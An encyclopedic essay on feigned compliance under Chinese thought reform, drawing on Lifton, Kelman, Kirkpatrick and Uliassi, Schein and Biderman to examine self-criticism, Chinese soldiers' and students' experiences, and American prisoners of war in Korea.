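# Feigned Compliance under Thought Reform and Coercive Re-education

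## What feigned conversion is and why regimes provoke it

Feigned compliance is the outward acceptance of a demanded belief by a person who privately rejects it. It occurs wherever those in power demand a change of mind as well as obedience. Many examples come from the twentieth century, when several governments ran prisons, camps and schools whose inmates had to renounce their convictions and profess new ones. The best-known programme is thought reform (*sixiang gaizao*), through which the Chinese Communist Party tried to remake people's beliefs by confession and re-education.

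In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961) describes a man he calls Robert Chao. Chao had studied in the United States and then worked for some twenty years, mostly as an administrator, publicist and diplomat, under the Nationalists, whom the Communists drove from mainland China in 1949. When the new government sent him for reform, he and the other men in his group discussed how best to approach it and agreed to be neither too progressive nor reactionary. Their instructors assumed that every man from the old society had a guilty past, so the men admitted to one in a way that would show how much they had improved since. "Everyone was acting to a certain extent," Chao told Lifton in Hong Kong in the mid-1950s. At the end of the course the party offered him a low clerical job in the countryside, and he now said of the Communists, "They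 are liars and I do not believe them."

### Compliance, belief and disguise

Herbert Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) presents a model of social influence that he first described in 1956 and that fits the gap between what Chao said and what he thought. In this model, a person complies when he accepts influence to get a favourable reaction from someone else, such as a reward, approval or escape from punishment. He internalizes when he accepts influence because it agrees with his own values. Feigned compliance is narrower than compliance in Kelman's sense, because many people go along with a demand without having any opinion on the matter, while the feigner has an opinion that contradicts what he says.

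Feigned and sincere agreement differ when nobody is watching. In an experiment Kelman published in 1958, Black college freshmen heard one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the 1954 Supreme Court ruling on school segregation. One speaker came across as having power over rewards and resources, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one that the speaker would see, one that he would not see but that they answered with him on their minds, and one that they answered without him watching or on their minds. Students who had heard the powerful speaker changed their opinions depending on whether he could see their answers, but those who had heard the credible speaker did not.

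The attractive speaker's listeners fell in between, holding their new opinion only while something kept him in their minds. Kelman calls this identification: taking on a belief to maintain a relationship that is part of how one sees oneself. He needed the term partly because his original distinction between public conformity and private acceptance could not describe what happened to the subjects of thought reform. He thought their underlying beliefs did change, but the new beliefs never became integrated with their own values and continued to need outside support.

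Pretence comes in two kinds. The historian Perez Zagorin, quoted in Mikanowski's *Captive Minds* (2024), defined dissimulation as "pretending not to be what one actually is" and simulation as "pretending to be what one actually is not". Zagorin was writing about early modern Europe, where members of persecuted churches did both. A former official dissimulates if he never mentions his opinion of the party, and simulates if he praises a policy at a meeting when he thinks it is robbery. Older moralists thought simulation much worse. Francis Bacon, in *Of simulation and dissimulation*, allowed dissimulation "in seasonable use" but a power to feign only "if there be no remedy".

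### Why obedience is not enough

Many governments punish open opposition but do not much care what a quiet citizen thinks, which leaves people room to hide their views. The Chinese Communists did care, and *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961), a study of American civilians imprisoned in China, traces part of the reason to doctrine. Marxists held that theory and action were one, so knowledge that led to no action was worthless, and a person who merely failed to support the cause was opposing it. The same doctrine divided people into friends and enemies, with nothing in between. Other communist states drew similar conclusions. The political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, quoted in the book, reported that Soviet secret police files stressed, first of all, whether a person was passive or active. Chao complained that the Communists allowed "no freedom of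 silence". A government that punishes silence pushes people who would otherwise have stayed quiet to feign agreement.

Belief also has practical advantages for a ruler. On Kelman's account, a subject who only complies behaves as required while someone can observe him, and observing people takes resources. A believer behaves as required even when unobserved, and he is also more useful. Schein, Schneier and Barker think the aim behind the official talk of creating a "new man" was to produce a worker who would obey the party completely but could still apply its line in unforeseen situations. The party criticised cadres for "bureaucratism" when they followed the line so slavishly that they ignored local conditions, which is how one would expect someone who merely complied to behave.

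The party's history made this kind of worker valuable. In the 1930s and 1940s its forces fought as scattered guerrilla units that depended on local peasants for food, and even the rank and file had to know enough doctrine to win the peasants over without help from headquarters. After the takeover, the party had so few trained administrators that it had to govern through the existing bureaucracy, whose members, like Chao, had traditionally served without attachment to any one ideology.

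It is easy to exaggerate how much seeking belief reduces a regime's need for surveillance, though. In *Brainwashing*, a paper he wrote shortly before the book came out, Schein notes that the party revived *pao chia*, an old system of mutual surveillance in which each citizen answered for several others and had to report any deviation in thought or action at once. Because a government cannot see belief, demanding it probably takes more informers than demanding obedience, until people actually believe.

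Conversions also put pressure on people who have not converted. Among the pressures that wore down Western prisoners in China, Schein lists confessions by people they respected and the company of cellmates who condemned everything they valued. Drawing on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, he argues that a lone dissenter can hardly hold out against three or more people who seem to have reached the same view independently. Confessions were also useful outside the prison. Schein, Schneier and Barker suspect that the party arrested many priests and medical missionaries to discredit the hospitals and missions they ran, and so justify taking the property. A faked conversion serves such purposes as well as a real one if the audience cannot tell the difference, so a prisoner who pretends in order to protect his own convictions still adds to the pressure on others.

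The practical reasons rested on a belief that wrong thinking could be cured. In a speech to party members in 1942, Mao Zedong compared correcting it to an operation for appendicitis, which the surgeon performs to save the patient. Later writers developed this into a theory that everyone who had lived in the old society carried its "ideological poisons", which only thought reform could remove. The belief that people were curable owed a good deal to Mao's situation in the 1920s. Classical Marxists expected correct political consciousness from urban workers, but China had few of them, and Mao had to build his revolution on peasants. The party leaders got round this difficulty by judging a person's class from his ideas instead of deducing his ideas from his class. By this reasoning, a landlord's son or a professor could learn to think like a proletarian, just as a peasant could.

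Schein, Schneier and Barker see the purpose of confession as the main difference between Chinese and Soviet practice. Soviet interrogators extracted confessions to justify a public trial before the state eliminated the victim, while Chinese interrogators treated confession as a step towards the prisoner's rehabilitation. The wish to re-educate captives was not unique to China, however. *Self-spoliation and forms of resistance in total institutions*, a study of an internment camp in communist Albania, describes a camp system that officials modelled on the Soviet Gulag and meant to indoctrinate internees as well as punish them.

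The medical language was at least partly sincere. Lifton stresses that the Chinese Communists saw their methods as morally uplifting and even therapeutic, though outsiders saw them as a set of coercive manoeuvres. This sincerity made honest refusal harder, because reformers who believed every patient was curable could treat a refusal as another symptom and continue the treatment. Prisoners who saw this had an incentive to fake the signs of recovery.

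It is doubtful that pressure produces more than the outward signs of conversion. In doctoral research published in 1953, Kelman had seventh-grade pupils listen to a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then write essays giving their views. He pressed one group hard to agree, with strong instructions and the promise of an attractive reward, and left another group much freer to choose. The pupils under pressure wrote the most conforming essays, but questionnaires before and after showed that the freer pupils changed their minds more, even those whose essays had disagreed with the message. The study used schoolchildren and a reward rather than prisoners and threats, but its result is consistent with Schein's survey of China at large, in which visitors met massive outward conformity while defectors said that group study and self-criticism (the required account of one's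 own political faults) had become superficial.

### Four outcomes

A person under this kind of pressure may refuse openly, feign acceptance, change in part, or convert. Schein's paper has examples of each among the Western civilians whom the Chinese imprisoned in the early 1950s. He estimates that perhaps fifty of them went through the full process of reform; most of the others were in prisons too inefficient to carry it out, or did not seem important enough. Some left China without making a damaging confession. Others confessed and retracted everything immediately after their release. Several alternated between sympathy for the Communist position and the Western one. A few remained convinced, years later and among hostile neighbours in the United States, that they had committed the crimes they had confessed to and that their captors had treated them leniently. Schein, Schneier and Barker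 quote one repatriate who declared on release, "I was absolutely guilty of the crime of espionage", but they found no evidence that any of these prisoners had worked for the American government. Schein calls conversions that lasted beyond captivity rare.

Refusal and conversion are the easier outcomes to recognise, but Lifton still labelled them cautiously. He called released prisoners who seemed to have accepted reform "apparent converts" and those who seemed to have rejected it "apparent resisters", because neither group was wholly what it seemed.

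Feigned acceptance and partial change are hard to tell apart. A prisoner who is pretending and one who half believes make the same confession in the cell, and both disown it once they are home. Kelman's concept of identification explains why the second prisoner's belief can vanish so completely. It depended on his ties to cellmates and instructors, and ended when those ties did. Several of the Americans in Schein's paper later wondered how they could ever have believed what they had professed in prison. After a few more years, some of them might have concluded that they had never believed it.

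A person may not know whether his own conversion is feigned. Chao began by pretending, and he told Lifton that the reform had failed because he disliked the job at the end of it. But the instructors kept asking him to connect the theory with his own life, and when he tried, he found some of the criticism fair, including that he had been self-seeking. He also noticed that he believed things more after writing them down than after only saying them. He called the Communists liars in his interviews, but in the same series he said that he had undergone "a great change", that he would never again be haughty to a servant, and that he now saw how insignificant the individual was. An interviewer who heard only the remark about liars would class him as a feigner. He is better described as partly changed, with a good deal of conscious acting.

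Schein thought it was usually impossible to hide one's feelings in small groups whose members competed to uncover one another's real attitudes, and that trying to do so drove people to genuinely reappraise their past. Chao's group is a partial exception, since its members had agreed on their tactics beforehand and had little wish to expose each other. They even ostracised a man for overacting the part of a progressive. Yet the sessions still affected Chao, which suggests that collusion can more easily hide a pretence from the authorities than keep the pretender from being changed by it.

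To call someone a feigner, one has to know what the authorities demanded, what the person gave them and held back, who else was harmed, and what remained when the pressure ended. The instructors wanted Chao to condemn his past in the party's terms. He admitted to selfishness before a group in which everybody's money, crimes and sins became common knowledge, but he held back his opinion of the Communists and his calculations about the job. In Hong Kong, with nobody left to satisfy, he kept his new manners and some of his new modesty. The harm to others varies most from case to case, and the person pretending is badly placed to judge it. According to Schein, Schneier and Barker, a "correct attitude" might require a citizen to denounce his family or divorce a politically awkward spouse, and a prisoner to help find other supposed criminals by denouncing them. Such denunciations do the same harm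 whether or not the speaker means them.

Most testimony about feigned conversion comes from people who had reasons to say they were only pretending. Lifton's Chinese subjects, for example, were refugees in Hong Kong, many of whom lived on charity or on work for the press, and in the first few sessions they tended to offer him anti-Communist clichés.

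## Self-criticism and displays of loyalty in Mao's China

Before 1949, Chinese governments mostly wanted obedience. The villagers who later fought in Korea had dealt with the state when it taxed them, drafted them or marched troops through, and Kirkpatrick and Uliassi (1959), in *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation*, conclude that nobody had expected them to agree with their rulers. Confucian teaching did value sincerity, but chiefly in those who governed. In a passage from the *Great Learning* quoted in Herak's *"Thought Reform" in China* (1979), the ancient kings who wished to order their states first had to extend their knowledge and make their thoughts sincere, and only people with wealth and leisure could follow their example. The Communist Party demanded sincere thoughts of everybody, and its officials judged sincerity by what people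 said and wrote, above all in the self-criticism (*jiantao*).

Party members went through this first. In 1942 Mao launched the Rectification Movement at Yan'an, the party's wartime base in the north-west. Cadres (party officials and organisers) studied set texts, looked in themselves for the faults these described, and wrote accounts of their lives. The next year Kang Sheng, who ran the security apparatus, turned the exercise into a hunt for spies. Interrogators extracted thousands of confessions, most of them false, and the party later had to clear many of those who confessed. Its leaders therefore had good reason to know, six years before they took power, that people under this kind of pressure would confess falsely.

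The party also used the method in its army. A soldier who had gone through basic training gave American interviewers a timetable with five hours a day of political lectures, examinations and discussion, compared with four and a half of physical training. In the evening, the men spent an hour analysing the day's work and criticising themselves and each other.

In September 1951 the premier, Zhou Enlai, called on intellectuals to reform their thinking, and over the following year university staff examined themselves in front of colleagues and students. A refugee whom Lifton calls George Chen told him about the sessions at Peking University, where Chen was then a first-year physics student. The head of Chen's department, an internationally known physicist, confessed to friendships with Nationalist leaders and to publishing for the sake of his own fame. The students disliked his muttered lectures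 as well as his politics, kept adding charges, and made him criticise himself four times before they let him finish. Other professors held out and then suddenly admitted they had been wrong.

In 1957 the party punished several hundred thousand people as "rightists", many of whom had criticised it at its own invitation. Early in 1958 it asked intellectuals, businessmen and members of the small non-Communist parties to "hand their hearts to the Party" by listing the disloyal thoughts they had kept to themselves. Workplaces competed to collect the most confessions. A person with few such thoughts therefore had a reason to invent some to prove his loyalty.

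The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966, added physical displays of loyalty to the written ones. People gathered before Mao's portrait in the morning to ask for his instructions and in the evening to report back, waved his book of quotations, and performed "loyalty dances". Red Guards, the student militants who took up Mao's call, forced teachers and officials to denounce themselves before crowds. A dance gives an observer much less to examine than a written life history, so it is probably easier to fake.

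### How people built a self-criticism

In a finished self-criticism, the writer generally named a fault, traced it to his class origin, identified the wrong idea at its root, expressed gratitude for the correction, and promised to change. One of the prisoners in Kirkpatrick and Uliassi's study, a former Nationalist officer, recalled the personal history he had written during his indoctrination. In it, he blamed "bourgeois habits" for his having been shy of criticism. He renounced personal friendship as bourgeois, along with his old idea of personal liberty. He then wrote that he had "begun to appreciate the new society" and that he must always identify himself with the group.

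People writing self-criticisms had a stock of labels for the wrong idea behind a fault, enough that they could always find something to confess. Another of Lifton's subjects, whom he calls Hu Wei-han, spent six months at a revolutionary university near Peking, one of the special colleges for remaking intellectuals. There "individualism" meant following one's own inclinations instead of the party's path, and "sentimentalism" meant letting attachments to family or friends get in the way of reform. Students could be guilty of "subjectivism" for approaching a problem from a personal viewpoint and of "objectivism" for standing back from it.

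The largest self-criticism exercise was the thought summary that each student wrote at the end of the course. Students had ten days to write 5,000 to 25,000 characters about their lives and family history, starting two generations before their birth. Officials wanted them to pay particular attention to class origin, and wanted young people from privileged families to denounce their fathers. Each student then read his summary to his small group. Every member had to sign it and take responsibility for approving it, which gave them all a motive to find faults in it first. Some students faced days of criticism and revised their summaries many times. The final version, with the officials' comments, stayed in the writer's personal file throughout his career.

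Officials returned drafts mainly because of what they left out. Hu's first summary, after an early course, was orthodox in form and content but rather short, and an activist accused him of concealing details. When he was slow to criticise his father, a cadre prodded him about it at every opportunity. A general admission of bad class attitudes was easy to make, so officials pressed for the particulars the writer was avoiding. Repetition also wore people down. Soldiers who had to rewrite their autobiographies told the American interviewers that wanting to be finished gave them a strong motive to "see your life as they wanted you to see it".

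People learned to write and speak in set formulas. Soldiers memorised slogans and Marxist terms to repeat on demand. People also learned to accuse themselves early, because an attack by the whole group was much worse. George Chen realised that the organisers wanted people to confess whatever they most wished to hide, so he confessed that his father had been a Nationalist official. Hu, who knew the theory better than most of his fellow students, admitted that his father had been kind to the peasants but condemned this kindness as worse than a cruel landlord's abuse, because it had made the ruling class more secure. His group accepted the summary, and the record included his father's generosity as well as the condemnation.

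Kirkpatrick and Uliassi classed the soldiers' offences as crimes of speaking, although the party called them errors of thinking. They reasoned that a man could comply, at least for a time, by changing only what he expressed. But using the party's formula could also affect the thinking of someone who had meant only to feign agreement. Hu told Lifton that after using the party's pattern of words for so long "you feel chained". He could say that he had believed some of his final summary to be false when he wrote it, but he could not tell which of the other parts he had believed.

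### The soldiers captured in Korea

Jeane Kirkpatrick, later the American ambassador to the United Nations, and Pio Uliassi worked at the Human Resources Research Office (HumRRO), a George Washington University body under contract to the US Army. The army wanted to know how to aim propaganda at Chinese troops. Their study draws on 43 interviews with Chinese soldiers captured in the Korean War. Some had chosen to return to China and others had refused. Another group spoke to the researchers in the United States, where the Nationalist government had sent them. They included farmers who had volunteered, students, former Nationalist soldiers and officers, and a Communist general who had served as a political commissar.

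Kirkpatrick and Uliassi acknowledged that this group excluded people at both extremes. Strong resisters had probably been sent to labour camps or shot before they could reach Korea, and complete believers would have died in battle rather than surrender. They doubted that this seriously affected their findings, but it probably does for the study of feigned compliance, because a group without refusers or zealots consists largely of people who compromise. The nearly universal conformity they found therefore cannot show how common pretence was in the Chinese army. Most of the men who described deceiving their superiors had also refused to go home, which gave them reason to play down any former belief. Several nevertheless admitted that they had once believed a good deal of what the party told them.

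The men had conformed quickly. One former Nationalist argued that a prosperous country would raise everyone to the level of the capitalist classes. His instructors locked him up alone for five days and interviewed him daily until he decided to say what they wanted. Most of the others never needed punishing, and few needed it more than once.

Kirkpatrick and Uliassi partly attribute this flexibility to compartmentalization. Most of the men kept their life under the Communists separate from their earlier lives and treated each demand as an isolated event. One man said he hated the Communists after a public trial, joined them when he was partly persuaded that they wanted to help people and saw a chance of promotion, then deserted because he had "never believed them". He seemed to feel no need to reconcile these statements. Compartmentalization may explain this, or he may have wanted to simplify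 his past when talking to his captors.

Kirkpatrick and Uliassi found it even more striking that the men felt so little guilt. New recruits from the Nationalist army had to attend "speak bitterness" meetings and denounce their old officers. Some of the charges were plainly false. Veterans of the war against Japan, for example, had to accept the claim that the Nationalists had never fought the Japanese. With two possible exceptions, the men who affirmed things they disagreed with showed no guilt or shame. They said "I had to" and did not seem to think anyone would want a better reason. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi connect this to a traditional Chinese view of life as compromise with forces one cannot change. Their own evidence supports a less sweeping explanation. Few of the men had known what the civil war was about, even among those who fought in it, so they betrayed little by denouncing a cause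 they had never held.

This reading fits the way the men ranked the statements they had to make. They minded abstract doctrine least. One man "disagreed very much" with the theory that humans had evolved from monkeys, but he was not angry at having to affirm it. The men resented statements that touched their own loyalties, such as that parents deserved no respect. The same man hated having to agree that all landlords grew rich by exploitation, because he believed that his father, a landlord, had simply worked hard. The men found it hardest to confess to their own crimes or describe their private feelings and intentions, which aroused anguish, hatred and a desire for revenge.

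Self-criticism required people to make the statements they found most painful. A soldier could recite dialectical materialism all morning without much discomfort, but then have to spend the evening explaining his own faults. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi found that fear led more directly to conformity in criticism meetings than anywhere else, and that disaffected men never became used to these meetings.

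The former Nationalist officer who had confessed to bourgeois habits suffered most from a letter he wrote to his old squad, whom the Communists were also indoctrinating. He urged the men to accept the party's programme and told them that he had given up everything to work and learn under the new system. He believed that he would die if he refused to write it. The Communists used the letter to win the men over. He was sure the men knew he had written under duress and would not hold him strictly responsible, but "it broke up something between us". He was convinced that they would no longer respond if he tried to organise them to resist.

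The letter strengthened his resolve to fight the Communists, so the pretence had protected his beliefs. He kept up his hopes by repeating to himself an old story about a captive prince whose conqueror made him eat excrement for ten years. The prince went home apparently broken and later came back with an army. But the prince still had followers. The officer had lost his by pretending, and with them the relationships through which he might have acted on his beliefs. When he later asked a friend to buy him civilian clothes for an escape, the friend, secretly a member of the party's youth group, informed on him.

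Kirkpatrick and Uliassi concluded that the regime lost very little from hidden dissent. Frightened men worked harder, joined in criticism more carefully and watched others more closely than relaxed men did, and some who had never believed made good careers in the army. The pretence broke down when the party attacked something personal. One man swore the party oath without privately agreeing to the part that renounced his family, and nobody noticed. He denounced the Communists in public only when he learned that they had executed his parents.

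Herak judges that thought reform often changed peasants inwardly, because with them it came closer to real education, but often failed with intellectuals, whom the party tended to manipulate. The soldiers' testimony partly supports this. Poor farmers who had volunteered were the least anxious about the new order, and were offered more food and greater respect. But Kirkpatrick and Uliassi found only one dedicated Communist among their respondents, the general. Many sympathisers had never thought through what the doctrine would require of them, and still expected to go home to their families.

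### Students who half believed

Lifton's fifteen Chinese subjects were mostly students and other educated people between twenty and thirty-five, and most had gone through reform at a university or revolutionary college. They had all left for Hong Kong, a move that favoured the young and unattached. Their accounts show much more inner conflict than the soldiers' do.

Hu arrived at the revolutionary university as a sympathiser who had worked with the Communist underground as a student. He became a group leader, reported on the other students while trying to say as little as possible, and criticised himself correctly but without warmth. He hid his growing opposition, which he called his "secret", and worried that he would reveal it by talking in his sleep. When another student, outwardly an activist, apparently drowned himself in a well, Hu concluded that he too must have been hiding something.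 Hu then learned that the Communists had imprisoned his father, who had followed Hu's advice and voluntarily handed over most of his land. He told nobody at the university and went on to write the summary that called his family exploiters.

Hu's dissent largely formed during the six months in which he hid it, whereas feigned compliance suggests a conviction that existed before the pressure and survived it. He also felt intense remorse, which the soldiers rarely reported, though it was over his father rather than the false things he had said. Kirkpatrick and Uliassi found no serious breakdowns among the men they interviewed, but Hu estimated that up to a third of the students had physical or psychological symptoms. The different settings may explain much of the difference. The officer who wrote the letter, describing the intensive schools, also mentioned men losing their minds or killing themselves.

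George Chen, who was fifteen when the Communists took power, accepted most of what his teachers said but could not produce the feelings expected of him. During the Chinese government's campaign falsely accusing the Americans of waging germ warfare in Korea, he believed the charge but could not imagine a bloodthirsty American, and he was ashamed of being less angry than his classmates. When he denounced his father, others told him how relieved they had been after doing the same. He felt he had done right, until a letter from home or something in his luggage reminded him of his family.

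Chen's opinions changed with his surroundings, much as Kelman's idea of identification predicts. He became critical of Communism on each of three visits to Hong Kong, and believed in it again when he returned to the mainland after the first two. After he finally decided to stay in Hong Kong in the 1950s, he dreamed six or seven times in ten days that he was back with his classmates or trying to reach them. The soldiers' dreams were dangerous because they might expose hostility to the party, and one soldier claimed that a political instructor had shot a man in his company for crying out in a nightmare. Chen's dreams suggest instead that some of his conformity had been attachment to his friends.

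### Nien Cheng, Ba Jin and Feng Youlan

Open refusal was rare but possible, even in the Cultural Revolution. Nien Cheng, a widow who had worked for Shell in Shanghai, spent six and a half years in a detention house from 1966 while interrogators tried to make her confess to spying for the British. In her memoir, *Life and Death in Shanghai*, she describes quoting Mao to argue with them and refusing to sign anything that admitted guilt. When the authorities released her in 1973, they announced that they had noticed an attitude of repentance, and she protested that she had nothing to repent. They were willing to record a conversion that she had refused even to feign. After her release, she learned that her only daughter had died while she was detained.

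The novelist Ba Jin confessed, and early in the Cultural Revolution he believed that he was guilty and needed reform. He later stopped believing his accusers but submitted to force and lied to get by until it was over. In *Random Thoughts*, the essays he published after Mao's death, he described himself in the early period as a slave at heart and judged his sincerity then more harshly than his later pretence. He also condemned himself for having joined in attacks on other writers to protect himself during the campaigns of the 1950s.

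Feng Youlan, the leading historian of Chinese philosophy, wrote repeated self-criticisms after 1949. In the 1970s he joined the campaign against Confucius, whose thought he had studied for much of his life. In the autobiography he wrote in his eighties, he returned to an old Confucian precept that a person should choose his words to establish his sincerity. He concluded that, to the extent he had attacked Confucius to win approval, he had established only falsehood.

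## American prisoners in the Korean War

The Chinese army put the Americans it captured in Korea through much the same lectures, group discussions and self-criticism as its own recruits. The prisoners cooperated a good deal, but almost none of them converted. Schein, who interviewed returning prisoners in 1953, concluded that most of what they had done for the Chinese came from the need to survive and had little to do with accepting communism.

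### The camps

Most of the American prisoners were captured in the winter of 1950–51, after China entered the war. The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War (1955), in *POW: The Fight Continues After the Battle*, counted 7,190 Americans captured during the war, of whom 2,730 died and 4,428 came home. On one march to the camps, 500 of 700 men died. The temporary compounds had too little food, shelter and medicine, and Schein puts deaths in the first six months of captivity at more than 40 per cent. The committee's figure for the whole war is 38 per cent, so he was presumably describing the men captured that winter.

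Most of the brutality came from the North Koreans. Chinese soldiers often welcomed captives with an outstretched hand and said they had liberated them. The Chinese "lenient policy" regarded prisoners as misguided men whom capitalists had tricked into fighting. A prisoner could earn good treatment by studying the communist case and collaborating to prove his sincerity, but the policy held that a man who refused to learn deserved harsh treatment and permanent imprisonment. The policy gave every prisoner a reason to look willing, especially that winter, when the Chinese offered more food and medicine to men who cooperated.

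In the spring of 1951, the Chinese moved the prisoners to permanent camps along the Yalu River, where food, shelter and medical care improved sharply. They separated the officers from the other men, and later the sergeants and corporals too. They put low-ranking or cooperative prisoners in charge of the squads and removed anyone else who began to lead. They also recruited informers, and often let prisoners know they had heard about a private conversation, so nobody could be sure of his friends. Before the separation, they would threaten to punish the whole group unless a senior officer signed a peace petition and ordered his men to sign it. If he tried to work out a compromise that would keep his men alive, junior officers often took him for a collaborator and stopped obeying him.

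Prisoners had to attend daily lectures and then discuss the conclusions while an instructor or a cooperative prisoner monitored them. The lectures were crude. One speaker told the men that very few Americans owned cars. The Chinese tried hard to win over factory workers, but some of them had heard the arguments at home and already had answers. Appeals for peace worked better, because many of the men were unsure why they were fighting in Korea. Prisoners signed petitions and sat on peace committees, and they put peace slogans in their letters because the Chinese would not deliver letters without them.

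The rewards were mostly small, such as fresh fruit, cigarettes, and food prizes for essays in the camp newspaper. The prizes always went to the most pro-communist entry. Prisoners who cooperated, called "progressives", could wear a peace dove on the lapel and move about more freely. The Chinese sent persistent resisters, called "reactionaries", to separate compounds, usually for hard labour.

The Chinese increased their demands in small steps. Global Dashboard, a policy website, describes how a prisoner might start by admitting that America had faults, then write and sign a list of them, and then share the list in a discussion group or on the radio. It quotes Schein, who concluded that only a few men avoided collaboration altogether, because most at some point did things that "seemed to them trivial" but that the Chinese could use.

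Self-criticism, which Chinese soldiers had found very painful, affected Americans differently. The camp authorities might accuse a man of spitting in a forbidden place and make him confess in front of his company, but he usually used enough slang to make the ceremony ridiculous. His audience was mostly on his side, whereas Chinese recruits had to find fault with one another. Schein thought that watching a comrade humiliate himself still had a considerable effect on the other men.

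### Playing it cool

Most prisoners settled into what came to be called "playing it cool". They cooperated as much as they needed to survive, tried not to help the propaganda effort, kept their feelings to themselves and waited. In the older vocabulary, this was mostly dissimulation, because they sat through the lectures and hid their opinions but did not usually claim to have become communists.

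Playing it cool could harm the men who did it. *A Prisoner of War Syndrome* (Strassman, Thaler and Schein, 1956) describes withdrawal as a defence against stress that can become dangerous when conditions are very bad. In its extreme form, which the paper calls apathy, a man stopped looking after himself, sometimes until he died. Many returning prisoners showed little emotion and avoided involvement with other people, and some took months to feel comfortable in close relationships again. Withdrawal helped a man protect his convictions, but it also impaired his judgment, which made him easier for his captors to use. A prisoner who trusted nobody could not ask a friend whether signing a petition would do any harm, and Schein thought much of the collaboration was unwitting or came from poor foresight.

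The Chinese limited their own success by isolating the men from each other. In Peking, where they had their best results with the Western civilians they had imprisoned, a prisoner's ties to his cellmates did much to change his mind. In the Korean camps they broke up the prisoners' groups, which made organised resistance difficult but left the men without such close ties.

Julius Segal led the most detailed count of how the men behaved. His team reviewed the histories of 3,323 returned soldiers for the US Army and classed 15 per cent as "participators", men whom the authorities had recommended for court-martial or dishonourable discharge. Another 5 per cent were "resisters", who had been recommended for decoration or had committed at least two distinct acts of resistance. The remaining 80 per cent were "middle men", about whom the team had little or no damaging information, or information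 that conflicted. Some of these men's actions had gone unreported, so the figure does not show that four men in five were neutral.

Other ways of counting gave very different results. Using Segal's figures, Farber, Harlow and West (1957), in *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, point out that if every prisoner had a duty to resist actively, 95 per cent failed. The Defense Advisory Committee reported that the services had questioned the conduct of 565 returned prisoners and cleared 373 or dropped their cases, which left 192, or about 4 per cent of those who came home, open to serious charges. Estimates of how many men committed at least one act of collaboration ranged from 10 to 70 per cent, depending on the criterion. Schein considered these estimates meaningless because the men themselves had found it so hard to judge what counted as collaboration.

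None of these counts measures belief, because the records don't distinguish a man who signed petitions he despised from one who was half persuaded. Schein's 1956 study of the returned prisoners describes some collaborators who were firmly convinced that they had been infiltrating the Chinese to gather intelligence. Schein regarded this as a convenient rationalization, though he also found that none of these men were ideologically confused when they came home. By their own account, at least, they were feigning compliance, and this story allowed them to feel loyal while they enjoyed the benefits of collaborating.

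### How interrogators got false confessions

The Chinese put much more pressure on captured airmen, from whom they wanted confessions to war crimes. Albert Biderman's *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) reports on interviews with the 235 Air Force men whom the Chinese returned after the armistice. About half had faced attempts to extort false confessions, and at least one other airman had died during such an attempt.

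Biderman listed eight methods the Chinese used to make a prisoner compliant. They isolated him, and they narrowed what he could see and think about, for example by keeping him in a bare room in darkness or constant bright light. They exhausted him with hunger, lack of sleep and long interrogations. They threatened him or his family, but occasionally did him a favour. They acted as if he was certain to cooperate. They degraded him with filth and insults, and they made him obey trivial rules until obedience became a habit. Biderman thought police and inquisitors had used such methods for centuries. He thought the Chinese were mostly inept at first, though their success rate tripled with experience.

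Biderman deliberately left physical torture off his list of coercive methods. Many of the men had met with violence, but rarely as part of a systematic effort to get a confession, and when interrogators did use it for that purpose, they were especially likely to fail completely. This may partly be because they were most likely to hit men who were already refusing. Biderman still considered pain relevant. A general fear of violence helped the interrogators, and a considerable number of the men had to stand or sit at attention for very long periods, in one case day and night for a week with only brief breaks. These men said that nothing could have been more excruciating.

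When an interrogator beats a prisoner, the two are in an obvious contest, but a prisoner forced to stand at attention hurts himself and uses up his will fighting his own body. He also comes to overestimate the interrogator's power, because he keeps standing to avoid something worse, although most interrogators could not or would not do more than slap and kick. Forced standing also let interrogators think of themselves as humane, and a released prisoner could truthfully say that nobody had laid a hand on him.

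Farber and colleagues try to explain why relief mattered as much as suffering. They describe the prisoner's condition as a combination of debility, dependency and dread, which the captors occasionally eased without warning. This unpredictable relief kept the prisoner's hope alive and taught him to repeat whatever he had been doing when it came, usually talking. After long isolation, he could welcome even an interrogation as company. The theory rests largely on laboratory studies of conditioning, but it explains why Chinese interrogators alternated between harshness and kindness, and why a prisoner who had given up completely was of no use to them.

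A compliant prisoner still had to learn what to confess, and this often took as long as breaking his resistance. The interrogators wanted him to behave for a long time as if he had committed specific crimes as the pawn of a political conspiracy, was sorry for them, and owed his new convictions to his patient captors. They seldom told him this openly. He had to guess the crimes, invent the details, and make them consistent with other prisoners' inventions and with Chinese ideas about the US Air Force. Some men who appeared to be resisting had not worked out what the interrogators wanted, and others were gratified when they finally did.

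The Chinese method was a poor way to produce propaganda. The North Koreans extracted false confessions from airmen faster and with less trouble, and Biderman thought the Chinese would have gotten the statements sooner by demanding them explicitly. Almost all the men balked at the self-abasement and ideological ranting that the Chinese wanted, and he doubted that these made a confession more valuable. He concluded that the Chinese interrogators were irrational, because their system required them to behave as if their own lie were true. They needed the prisoner to act out a conversion, which delayed the confession.

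Very few men simply confessed or refused. Biderman arranged their possible responses on a scale from complete resistance to complete compliance. Near the middle were men who admitted "objective guilt", meaning that their actions had been criminal in effect whatever their motives, and men who wrote a confession but would not sign it. Some bargained for a lesser crime, or alternately confessed and retracted. Others sabotaged their confessions with obvious contradictions, or hid messages in them that outsiders might notice but the interrogator would not. Closer to complete compliance were men who met every explicit demand and pretended to accept their guilt, and men who tried to anticipate what their captor wanted and pretended to repent.

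No prisoner reached the end of the scale, where he would believe in his guilt and commit himself to his captors. Every man the Chinese pressed hard and persistently fell between the extremes, and in almost all of them resistance predominated. Biderman did not count how many men gave each response, so his study cannot show how common pretended repentance was. The men were also talking to the Air Force, which could discipline them, so they had good reason to describe any cooperation as insincere.

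### The germ-warfare confessions

On 21 February 1952, the communist governments stepped up a worldwide campaign accusing the United States of using biological weapons in Korea. Their interrogators then heavily pressured captured flyers to confirm the charge. The Defense Advisory Committee listed 78 men as having been under various forms of duress, 38 of whom signed germ-warfare confessions.

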